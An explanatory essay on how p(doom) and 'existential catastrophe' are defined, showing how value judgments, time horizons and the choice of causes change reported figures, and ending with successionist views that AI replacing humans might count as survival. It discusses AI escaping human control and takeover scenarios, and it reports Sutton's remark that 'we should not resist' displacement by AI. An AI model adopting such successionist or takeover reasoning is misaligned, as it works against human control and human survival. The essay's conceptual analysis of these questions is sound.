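# Value judgments in definitions of existential catastrophe and p(doom)

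## What a p(doom) figure reports

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a terrible and lasting outcome. People usually give it as a percentage. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

The figure is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects an event given what that person knows. People arrive at the number by judgment because nobody can count past cases of AI ending a civilization the way an insurer can count past house fires. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the danger at 10% to 20%, and told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

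The usual way to discipline a guess does not work well here either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises tying a forecast to something objective, setting a deadline, and waiting. But if a forecast that everyone will die comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. Forecasters can still follow part of Tetlock's advice by stating exactly which event the probability is for, and much of the confusion about p(doom) comes from people who do not.

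### Where the term came from

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on the online forum LessWrong. Tyler, a sceptic writing about the end of the world in general, asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) and suggested that some of them wanted attention. The expression then became shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a loose network of people who like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs.

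The term p(doom) reached the general public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring, Hinton left Google with a warning about the technology, and journalists began asking well-known researchers for their number. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave about 20% that July. Some people who worry about AI soon criticized the term. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that it was ambiguous, put off ordinary listeners, and had become a sign of group membership.

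A second, much larger wave of attention came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that public agreement from senior people still at the company was new.

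Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, set Hubinger's figure beside several others: 10% to 20% from Hinton for extinction, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest, but this doesn't show that he is the most worried, because the figures cover different outcomes. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, whereas many outcomes short of that could count as going really, really badly. A person who gave extinction a 5% chance and other very bad outcomes 20% could give the same 25% figure as Amodei and still be less worried about extinction than Hubinger.

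Explanations written for newcomers that month differed on what counts as doom. Scribner told readers that doom is "in the eye of the beholder". A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) solely as the probability that AI causes human extinction.

### Two standard definitions, and the moral words in them

Many people who want a term broader than extinction use "existential catastrophe", and call the risk of one "existential risk" (or x-risk). Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the best-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers both the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, in *The precipice* (2020), is "the destruction of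 humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

"Desirable" is openly a moral word. Anyone who applies Bostrom's definition has to say which developments are worth wanting, and people disagree about that.

The value judgment in "potential" is easier to miss because the word sounds factual, as when an engineer speaks of a river's potential to generate power. Ord means potential for something good, so a reader who applies his definition needs a view about what is good. Humanity could turn into a permanent tyranny, but Ord classes that as potential lost. The examples in his book include an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization carries on but in a terrible form "with little or no value". The research group Convergence Analysis made the value judgment explicit in *are existential risks just about humanity*, which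 expands Ord's wording so that a catastrophe destroys the potential to cause "morally valuable outcomes".

Both definitions are evaluative, meaning that they use a moral term. A descriptive definition, such as "fewer than 5,000 humans are alive in 2100," uses no moral term, and a census could settle whether it had been met. With an evaluative definition such as "the loss of most of the future's value," two historians in 2100 could agree on every fact about the preceding century and still disagree about whether that loss had taken place.

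People often mix the two kinds in conversation. The AI researcher Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which combines a descriptive event with an open-ended moral comparison. Benthall (2026), in a post that takes Marks's phrase as its title, asked which outcomes are similarly bad. The phrase does not specify them, so readers who supply different answers will attach the same probability to different events.

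### The sum behind the figure

A little arithmetic separates the factual part of a p(doom) from the moral part. Write down a list of possible outcomes, and call any one of them *s*. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, so that no two can both happen, and between them they must cover every possibility. Give each outcome a probability P(*s*), so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Then go down the list and mark the outcomes that count as doom. The rule for marking them is the inclusion rule. P(doom) is the total probability of the marked outcomes:

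p(doom) = Σ P(*s*), summed over every outcome *s* that the inclusion rule marks as doom.

Suppose a person called Ana has the beliefs below. The outcomes and numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Ana's probability | If only extinction counts | If loss of control also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 5% | doom | doom |
| Humans live well but no longer control their collective future | 20% | not doom | doom |
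| Humans keep control | 75% | not doom | not doom |
| **p(doom)** | | **5%** | **25%** |

Ana can truthfully report 5% or 25%. Her expectations about the world are the same in both cases, and she cannot choose between the numbers by gathering evidence about AI. She has to decide whether a comfortable life under the control of machines is a catastrophe.

Two people can also report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how likely each outcome is. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 25% chance that everyone dies, a 5% chance that humans live well without control, and a 70% chance that humans keep control. If he counts only extinction, he reports 25%. If Ana counts loss of control as well, she also reports 25%, even though Ben thinks extinction is five times as likely as she does.

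In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a p(doom) of 5% to 50%, and explained that it depended on the definition of doom. That range is wider than the gap between the estimates of many people who consider themselves opponents.

P(*s*) is an empirical belief. It should change when someone learns how well a safety technique works, or how fast AI systems are improving. The inclusion rule is largely a value choice, though people sometimes pick a rule for convenience. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that "x-risk" will mean extinction by AI, and he discusses only that. This limits the subject of his essay without committing him to the view that losing control would be fine.

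Factual disagreements can also affect which outcomes people count as doom when the list of outcomes is too coarse. One person might not count "humans live well without control" as doom because she expects the good life to last, while another does because he expects the machines to turn on us eventually. They may have the same values but disagree about what happens next. The remedy is to split the outcome in two (the good life lasts; the good life ends badly) and ask each person for both probabilities.

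### Details that vary without any moral disagreement

Even people who share an inclusion rule can be answering different questions, most often because they use different time horizons. King lists several meanings people have given p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or at any point in the indefinite future. The choice of horizon can change the estimate substantially. Harford describes a project in which AI systems estimated the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Quoting either number without its date would leave out most of the information.

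Writers can easily misstate the date attached to a p(doom) figure. Shendruk quotes Hubinger on "the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036, but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. That forecast is far more alarming than Hubinger's.

A p(doom) figure also depends on which causes the respondent counts. According to King, many people use the term for dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and climate change. The forecasts that Harford cites put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, compared with under 5% for AI. Some causes are borderline. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills nearly everyone, some people will call that an AI catastrophe and others will blame the terrorists. Axios includes deliberate misuse of powerful AI among the paths to doom, along with AI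 systems escaping human control. A respondent who thinks only of loss of control will leave out misuse and give a lower number for that reason alone.

Then there is the question of whether the figure is conditional. Some people report the probability of doom full stop. Others report the probability of doom if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, or if someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. When only AGI could cause the doom in question, a simple product connects the two figures:

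P(doom) = P(AGI is built) × P(doom, if AGI is built).

Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 25% chance of doom by that date if it arrives. Their unconditional p(doom) is 10%, and both 25% and 10% are correct reports of their beliefs. The condition can also concern what people do. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in a remark quoted by Axios that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment", meaning better methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Someone could agree with him and still have a low overall p(doom) if they expect those methods to arrive in time. A commenter on King's post pointed out that the probability of doom might be a lot lower with effective global regulation than if nobody acts, and that a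 bare p(doom) doesn't show which condition the speaker has in mind.

A person may even hold two figures at once. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10% to 20% after taking other experts' opinions into account. Neither figure is a mistake, but a reader who sees only one needs to know whether it accounts for other experts' opinions.

### Two moral views behind the inclusion rule

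Even when a question clearly specifies the time horizon, the cause and the condition, people can still disagree about what is worth preserving. Many disagreements over what counts as doom stem from two views in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and how well they should live.

On the total view, a future is better the greater the sum of welfare across everyone who ever lives. Extinction then ends the lives of everyone alive and prevents all the good lives that would have followed, a loss that Benthall describes as lasting until "the burn-out of the sun".

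On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, so failing to create happy people is not a comparable loss. Killing everyone alive would still be a horror on this view, but its scale would be closer to the one implied by a calculation from Gowers. Gowers calculates, without endorsing either theory, that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves over eight million lives in expectation.

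People with either view can mark "everyone dies" as doom, so the choice between the views may not affect a p(doom) that covers only extinction. It can affect Ana's second row. Suppose the machines look after eight billion people and their descendants very well, but never let humanity grow or leave the Earth. On the total view, this could forfeit nearly everything the future might have contained, which is a strong reason to mark it as doom. Someone with a person-affecting view can leave it unmarked because nobody in that outcome is badly off.

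## Choosing the kind of definition

Ana could mark her three outcomes one at a time. Real lists of possible futures are much longer, so most people use a general definition of existential catastrophe to decide which outcomes to include. Greaves tests the main definitions against awkward cases, starting with the definition based on extinction and then turning to those based on lost value and lost potential.

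### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. This definition covers the outcome most people think of first and contains no moral terms.

One problem is that humans will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run out of usable energy. Only extinction before then is a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision. Another is that humans might slowly evolve into a different species without anyone dying young, which would leave *Homo sapiens* extinct. Greaves sees no cause for concern in that alone, and takes a similar view of some replacements by AI.

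She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, where "sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. "Earth-originating" works better than "on Earth" because if humans settled other planets and lived well there after the Earth became uninhabitable, nothing catastrophic would have happened. And if life from Earth died out, the survival of unrelated aliens would not make up for the loss.

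The revised wording still has no openly moral term, but it is based on the moral view that intelligence and the capacity for well-being are the things about humans worth preserving. Someone who cares about humanity in particular, with its families, languages and religions, would choose different words.

The revision can also exclude the death of every human. A forum commentary on Greaves's paper argues that another intelligent species might evolve after we were gone, in which case our extinction would not be an existential catastrophe. The commentary estimates a chance of about 0.05% that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would be an existential catastrophe. This is e^(−1,000/132), the chance that nothing suitable evolves in a billion years if the average wait is 132 million years. The estimate is very confident for one based on a single case. A person who accepted it could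 expect a pandemic to kill everyone and still report almost no existential risk from it.

A more common complaint is that defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow. Greaves lists several futures that seem about as bad as extinction. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and most people live badly from then on. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which a superintelligent AI takes power and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

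An extinction-only definition can also identify the wrong event as the catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a hypothetical regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover had already done most of the damage.

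### Loss of actual value

One way to include these cases is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure excludes the pleasures of aliens we never meet, because our extinction would not affect them.

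This definition requires a much larger value judgment than the extinction definitions do. To apply it, a person has to judge how good a whole future is and roughly how much better it is than another.

It also makes whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depend on what happens afterward. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the world, and the regime looks permanent. If rebels overthrow it after ten years and humanity recovers, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. People living through it could only say that it probably was. They can still report a p(doom), since estimating a probability doesn't require knowing the outcome.

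The definition has a stranger result because small actions can have enormous consequences. If you help somebody across the road, you slightly change the timing of their day, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. If one of those children grows up to found a permanent tyranny, the definition counts your help as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd but doesn't think it refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the tyranny, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster, so the result gives no one a reason to stop helping people across the road.

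She considers excluding such cases by counting only the harm contained in the event itself, just as we count a tsunami's deaths as part of the tsunami. But this would exclude extinction too, because most of the loss from extinction is spread over the ages in which people would otherwise have lived. It would be better to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but then it is simpler to define catastrophe by expected value.

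### Loss of expected value

The expected value of the future is an average over everything that might happen. You multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, and add up the results. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed in 2015 that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns the idea into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

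E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

- V is the value of a possible future.
- p stands for the probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports at a particular time.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the future, using those probabilities.
- C is the event we are testing, and p_C stands for the probabilities after we suppose that C happens.
- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and p_X stands for the probabilities after we suppose that X happens.
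- α (alpha) is the threshold, a fraction below 1.

The left side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. The parameter α sets how large the first must be as a share of the second. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. She leaves it vague on purpose because she thinks the concept itself is vague. If the future is worth 70 units more than extinction, C must destroy more than 63 units when α is 90% and more than 35 when α is 50%.

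Switching a definition from actual to expected value can change a person's p(doom) without changing their beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI-backed dictatorship takes over. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that people soon overthrow it and recover fully, and a 60% chance that it lasts and leaves the future no better than extinction. If she counts actual losses, only a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe, so this scenario adds 6 percentage points to her p(doom).

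Now let her count expected losses, on a scale where a free future is worth 100 and extinction 0. Before the takeover the future has an expected value of 94, and afterwards it has 40. The takeover destroys 57% of the expected value, so with α at 50% it is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if rebels later succeed. The same scenario now adds 10 points. (With α at 90% it would add nothing.)

Greaves also wants the loss to be permanent. To explain why, she gives a deliberately unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, this could destroy as much expected value as extinction. She allows that we may want to exclude this case to focus on dangers that would make the whole future worse. Her preferred definition therefore counts an event only if it permanently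 destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future.

### Bad news and bad events

To apply the formula, we suppose that C happens, and there are two ways to do this. The obvious way is conditioning, which means adjusting every probability as you would if you learned that C is true. Greaves tests conditioning with a case she calls secret lock-in.

Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win. But the regime has AI technology that makes it impossible to remove, and only its inner circle knows this. One day everyone finds out. Is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

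Suppose the public's evidence before the discovery supports only a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and the future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't. The expected value of the future is then 90. Conditioning on the discovery raises the chance of permanence to nearly 100% and lowers the expected value to nearly 0. So the discovery passes the test for an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed a disaster that had already happened.

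The other way to suppose C is counterfactual imaging, which Greaves borrows from work on decision theory. You imagine that C happens and change only what C would cause. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent. In the 10% of cases where it was already permanent, it stays so. In the other 90% it can still fall, and the imagined evidence is misleading. The expected value stays at 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

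Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, but says a person could reasonably count the discovery as a catastrophe. Doing so would not obviously lead anyone to waste resources preventing the discovery, since people cannot avoid learning bad news without also giving up the chance of learning good news.

The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary talk about AI. If a laboratory announces that its safety method does not work, people may raise their p(doom) a great deal, because the announcement is evidence about the danger. But the announcement is itself a step towards disaster only if it causes someone to act worse.

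Waiting for the event to see whether people's expectations fall cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to have expectations. The test would also miss a dictatorship that hides its permanence.

The formula also has trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone knew about it, then supposing in 2023 that it had happened would change no probabilities, so the formula would show no loss. Greaves answers that the tyranny was a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it began.

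An alternative is to define a catastrophe as a large fall in expected value calculated from objective chances, such as a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads. These chances don't depend on what people believe, so a tyranny can have almost no chance of ending even if all its subjects think otherwise. But it is hard to decide which science should supply the chances, since physics, psychology and political science describe the same events at different levels. Greaves leans towards evidence-based probabilities because they avoid this complication, but she thinks others could reasonably choose differently.

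### People who do not think extinction is terrible

Under the formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. This works only if extinction is very bad, which Greaves explicitly assumes.

Some people reject the assumption that human extinction would be bad. On a person-affecting view, it is unclear how bad extinction would be, particularly if it were painless. People who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness may doubt that it would be bad at all. Others think humans do so much harm to animals that the world would be better without us.

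If someone thinks extinction is only slightly bad, the threshold is so low that a fairly ordinary misfortune could qualify as an existential catastrophe. The formula also gives absurd results for someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. For example, if they value humanity's future at −100 and extinction at 0, and α is 50%, the right side of the formula is −50. An event that doesn't change the expected value of the future would then count as an existential catastrophe, because 0 is greater than −50.

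People who do not mind extinction may still have a use for the concept of existential catastrophe. Most of them would agree that a permanent global tyranny would be a disaster on the largest scale. Greaves concludes that they need a different standard for measuring loss, and that the right one depends on why they do not mind extinction. If their reason is the harm humans do to animals, for example, they could measure a loss against the value of human lives alone. She does not work out a general replacement.

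Asking for the chance of "extinction or something equally bad" limits what a survey can achieve, because respondents may disagree about how bad extinction is. A respondent who thinks painless extinction is no great loss will count far more outcomes as "equally bad" than the question was meant to cover.

### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk have defined it by lost potential, following Bostrom and Ord. The wording is still standard in work on AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's version, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the same idea to distinguish permanent losses of control from those that society could reverse.

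"Potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects first that, strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back where it was. Her second, more practical objection uses a case she calls "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it.

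Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and the expected value of the future was 70 before a dictator took over. A lasting dictatorship is worth 0, and a successful revolt would restore the expected value to 70. If the chance of a successful revolt is 1%, the expected value after the takeover is 0.7.

| | Before the takeover | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 |
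| Expected value | 70 | 0.7 |

If "potential" means the value of the best possible future, humanity has lost none of it in the takeover. Greaves thinks the takeover plainly is an existential catastrophe, so this meaning is unsuitable. If "potential" means expected value instead, humanity has lost 99% of it, which is enough for an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar example against Bostrom's definition, which requires the destruction of potential to be permanent. If the takeover does not count as a catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event we should try hardest to prevent. But if it does count and the people then escape, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this dilemma by defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. The takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, and a later escape is an "existential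 eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. If the chance of escape disappears instead, that is another existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the little expected value that was left.

"Potential" could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this because many of the disasters people fear involve humanity acting badly. A permanent dictatorship looks much less threatening if we assume that everyone, including the dictator, will follow the best policy available. That leaves plain expected value as the sensible meaning of "potential", and she would prefer people to say that this is what they mean.

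Ord has a partial answer to this. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which he counts cases with a "remote chance of recovery", provided that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". He would therefore count the dictatorship with the escape hatch. But he deliberately does not define how the set of possible futures determines our potential, and he leaves the threshold vague. Readers have to make both choices before they can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe.

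### Catastrophes without a single event

Every definition so far treats an existential catastrophe as an event. Ord means this strictly, describing the catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI could also ruin civilization gradually. Disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption could each weaken the institutions people depend on, until a modest shock caused an irreversible collapse.

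A definition by expected value can miss slow decline if we test each event separately. If 22 setbacks each destroyed a tenth of the remaining expected value, together they would destroy about 90% of the initial expected value, though none would come near even the 50% threshold. The simplest fix is to let a long process count as one event. Someone who asks for a p(doom) should say whether it does, because otherwise a respondent who worries mostly about slow decline could give a low number.

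### The charge that "potential" hides a utopia

The objections so far have come from people who share the general aim and want a better definition. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the aim itself. They argue that the leading definitions carry a "techno-utopian" ideal that most people do not hold. This ideal combines the total view with transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism is the belief that it would be valuable for humans to become, or give way to, greatly enhanced beings. Strong longtermism is the belief that in some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future.

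Cremer and Kemp's clearest evidence is Bostrom's classification of existential risks, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, a state in which our descendants have roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. They point out that if humans lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, this would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

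Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, similarly argues that a definition shouldn't assume the total view or its relatives, although Arepo strongly favours such views. Under the broad concept, it would be an existential catastrophe if humans lived happily on Earth until the Sun died but never spread to other stars. It would also be one if everyone in the world gave up these views and so lost interest in filling the universe with people.

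Defenders can reply that the standard wording leaves open what counts as valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that by "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. A person who cares most about equality can therefore class a rich, spacefaring caste society as a catastrophe under their definition, and a billion years of fair and simple farming as a success. Ord has also argued that people can come to care about existential risk from many moral starting points. In a 2019 talk he listed the harm to people now alive, the loss of the future, our debts to past generations, the recklessness such a disaster would show in us, and the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe.

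Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply. They accept that the later definitions are neutral as worded, but say that writers still interpret them using the old ideal. For instance, Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he does not explain why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They also object to Ord's plan for humanity to make itself safe before it begins a "long reflection" on which future would be best. They argue that we cannot know what threatens our potential until we have decided what that potential is.

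People with very different ideals can agree to prevent an asteroid strike because it would remove so many plausibly good futures. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and it partly answers the timetable problem. People still disagree about cases like a halt to technological progress, which some fear and others would welcome. The five moral starting points Ord lists all give reasons to prevent extinction, but they do not show that people who start from different places would agree on which futures without extinction are catastrophes.

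The reply therefore saves the definition but makes probabilities harder to compare. If each person may define "potential" by their own ideal, a p(doom) based on the word means little until we know which ideal the speaker has in mind. Ord's published estimate of existential risk over the coming century, about one in six, reflects his own view of which futures would waste our potential. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction, which is a different quantity.

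They propose dividing the subject. Scientists would study what could cause extinction or a global catastrophe, and how likely it is. A much wider public would discuss the separate ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth having. They admit that risk analysis will always involve some values, but think researchers could keep far more value judgments out of the probabilities.

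### Reserving the term for extinction

If the value judgments come from the non-extinction cases, one solution is to drop those cases from the definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They found that both critics and supporters of AI safety use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. They acknowledge that philosophers also include permanent collapse and dystopia, but argue that debates about AI are mostly about extinction, so the narrower meaning fits what most speakers have in mind.

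The proposal lets people who disagree about the ideal society discuss the same event, without putting a value on the whole future or choosing α. Someone indifferent to extinction can still estimate its probability, whereas the benchmark definition would give them a nonsensical result.

It also excludes from Ana's figure her 20% chance that humans live on without control, and it would exclude a 20% chance of permanent slavery too. It would count the panda-like survivors in *Beyond Existential Risk* as a success. The claim about usage is less convincing now than when Swoboda and colleagues made it, because some of the most prominent warnings of autumn 2026, including Christiano's, were about permanently losing control of AI.

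Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest a more modest rule, which is to say "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everyone understands it, and to keep "existential risk" for discussions that need the wider idea. This gives most of the clarity of the narrow definition while keeping the only common name for the other disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of civilization or agency, in which people survive but can no longer shape their future.

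People can apply this advice to p(doom) by giving two numbers, one for extinction and one for every other outcome they count as doom. The extinction figure is easier to compare between people, though it still depends on whether "humanity" means only our biological species or includes whatever might come after it.

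## Deciding whether AI successors count as survival

Suppose there are no humans left in 2300. Billions of AI systems, descended from ones that people built in the twenty-first century, live on Earth and around nearby stars, with their own science, friendships and quarrels. One person might say that humanity died out, while another might say that it has descendants who are doing well. Even if both gave this future the same probability, only the first would include it in their p(doom).

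Writers often call people who would accept or welcome this future "successionists". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that their ideas have gradually gained momentum. Some work in the AI industry. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price that named this group the "cheerful apocalyptics". A low p(doom) from someone in the industry could therefore mean either that they expect people to survive or that they would not mind much if AI took our place.

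### What the standard definitions leave open

Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". AI systems come from Earth and could be intelligent, so their survival would avoid extinction under this definition even if every human had died. Bostrom chose the phrase deliberately. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he denies that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". But his example is of humans who evolve, or modify themselves, until they no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. The same wording also covers machines killing eight billion people, which is much harder to accept as survival.

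Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also covers a "paperclip maximizer", because such a machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. This is the field's standard example of an AI with a worthless goal, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom's definition can class its takeover as a catastrophe only through the clause about "desirable future development".

Ord says that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", "humanity" in his definition should include them. A moral agent is a being that can respond to moral reasons, and Ord focuses on humans because they are the only such beings we know of. Greaves's revised definition instead requires successors to be intelligent and sentient.

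The two tests can give different results. AI systems that think carefully about right and wrong and act on their conclusions, but feel nothing, could count as humanity under Ord's wording, yet they lack the sentience that Greaves asks for. Contented minds with no grasp of morality would have that sentience but fail Ord's test. Greaves adds in a footnote that AI without feelings could wipe out humanity without causing an existential catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings who lived well. Her underlying requirement is that many beings, whoever they are, have good lives throughout the long future.

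### Successors as our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec called the machines that would replace us "the children of our minds". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes him as welcoming the "post-biological" age in which they would flourish. The comparison to children is attractive because parents expect their children to outlive them and change things, and do not usually regard this as a defeat.

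Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), made a fuller case in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four steps:

- No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
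- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton argued in four steps that succession, either to AI or to AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps, but they concern what will happen, and Sutton himself said that the possible outcomes include bad ones.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI and can change it on purpose. Sutton sees this move from copying to design as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of causing it. He also said that "it's our choice" whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or be horrified because they are not us. If he is right, people disagree about p(doom) partly because they make different choices about whether to regard AI systems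 as family.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. He suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat a child, trying to make it honest and unwilling to do harm without planning its whole life. Sutton answered that people should also seek "voluntary" change rather than impose it. This position is more demanding than his earlier remarks, quoted by Truthdig, that AI might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist".

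Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, would accept an AI takeover only by a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, which requires more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three. This is the weakest part of the definition, because a paperclip maximizer could be cleverer and harder to destroy than all of us together without having moral value. Faggella also shows some concern for people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites him in noting that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, while remaining open to a future in which digital species replace us.

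The cosmologist Martin Rees has discussed a different condition, that AI successors be conscious, in an episode of Faggella's podcast called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. To be conscious is to have experiences. A civilization of machines without consciousness might build cities and prove theorems, but the machines would not enjoy any of it.

### Would the successors be conscious, and would they live well?

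For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that such minds are possible in principle, 73% that one will eventually be created, and 50% that one will be created by 2050. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

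Respondents agreed much less about whether these minds would be happy. They were told to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and they rated the total welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of respondents expected more suffering than happiness.

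A forecaster cannot apply these numbers directly to a world without humans, because many of the respondents' reasons were about how humans would treat digital minds. Some reasons were hopeful, such as that people might design the minds to be happy or that companies might find that happy minds work better. Respondents also gave reasons for concern, including that people might use digital minds as tools, neglect their welfare or give them tedious work. Most of these reasons would no longer apply once humans were gone. Digital minds might still be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences, which was another reason respondents gave for hope.

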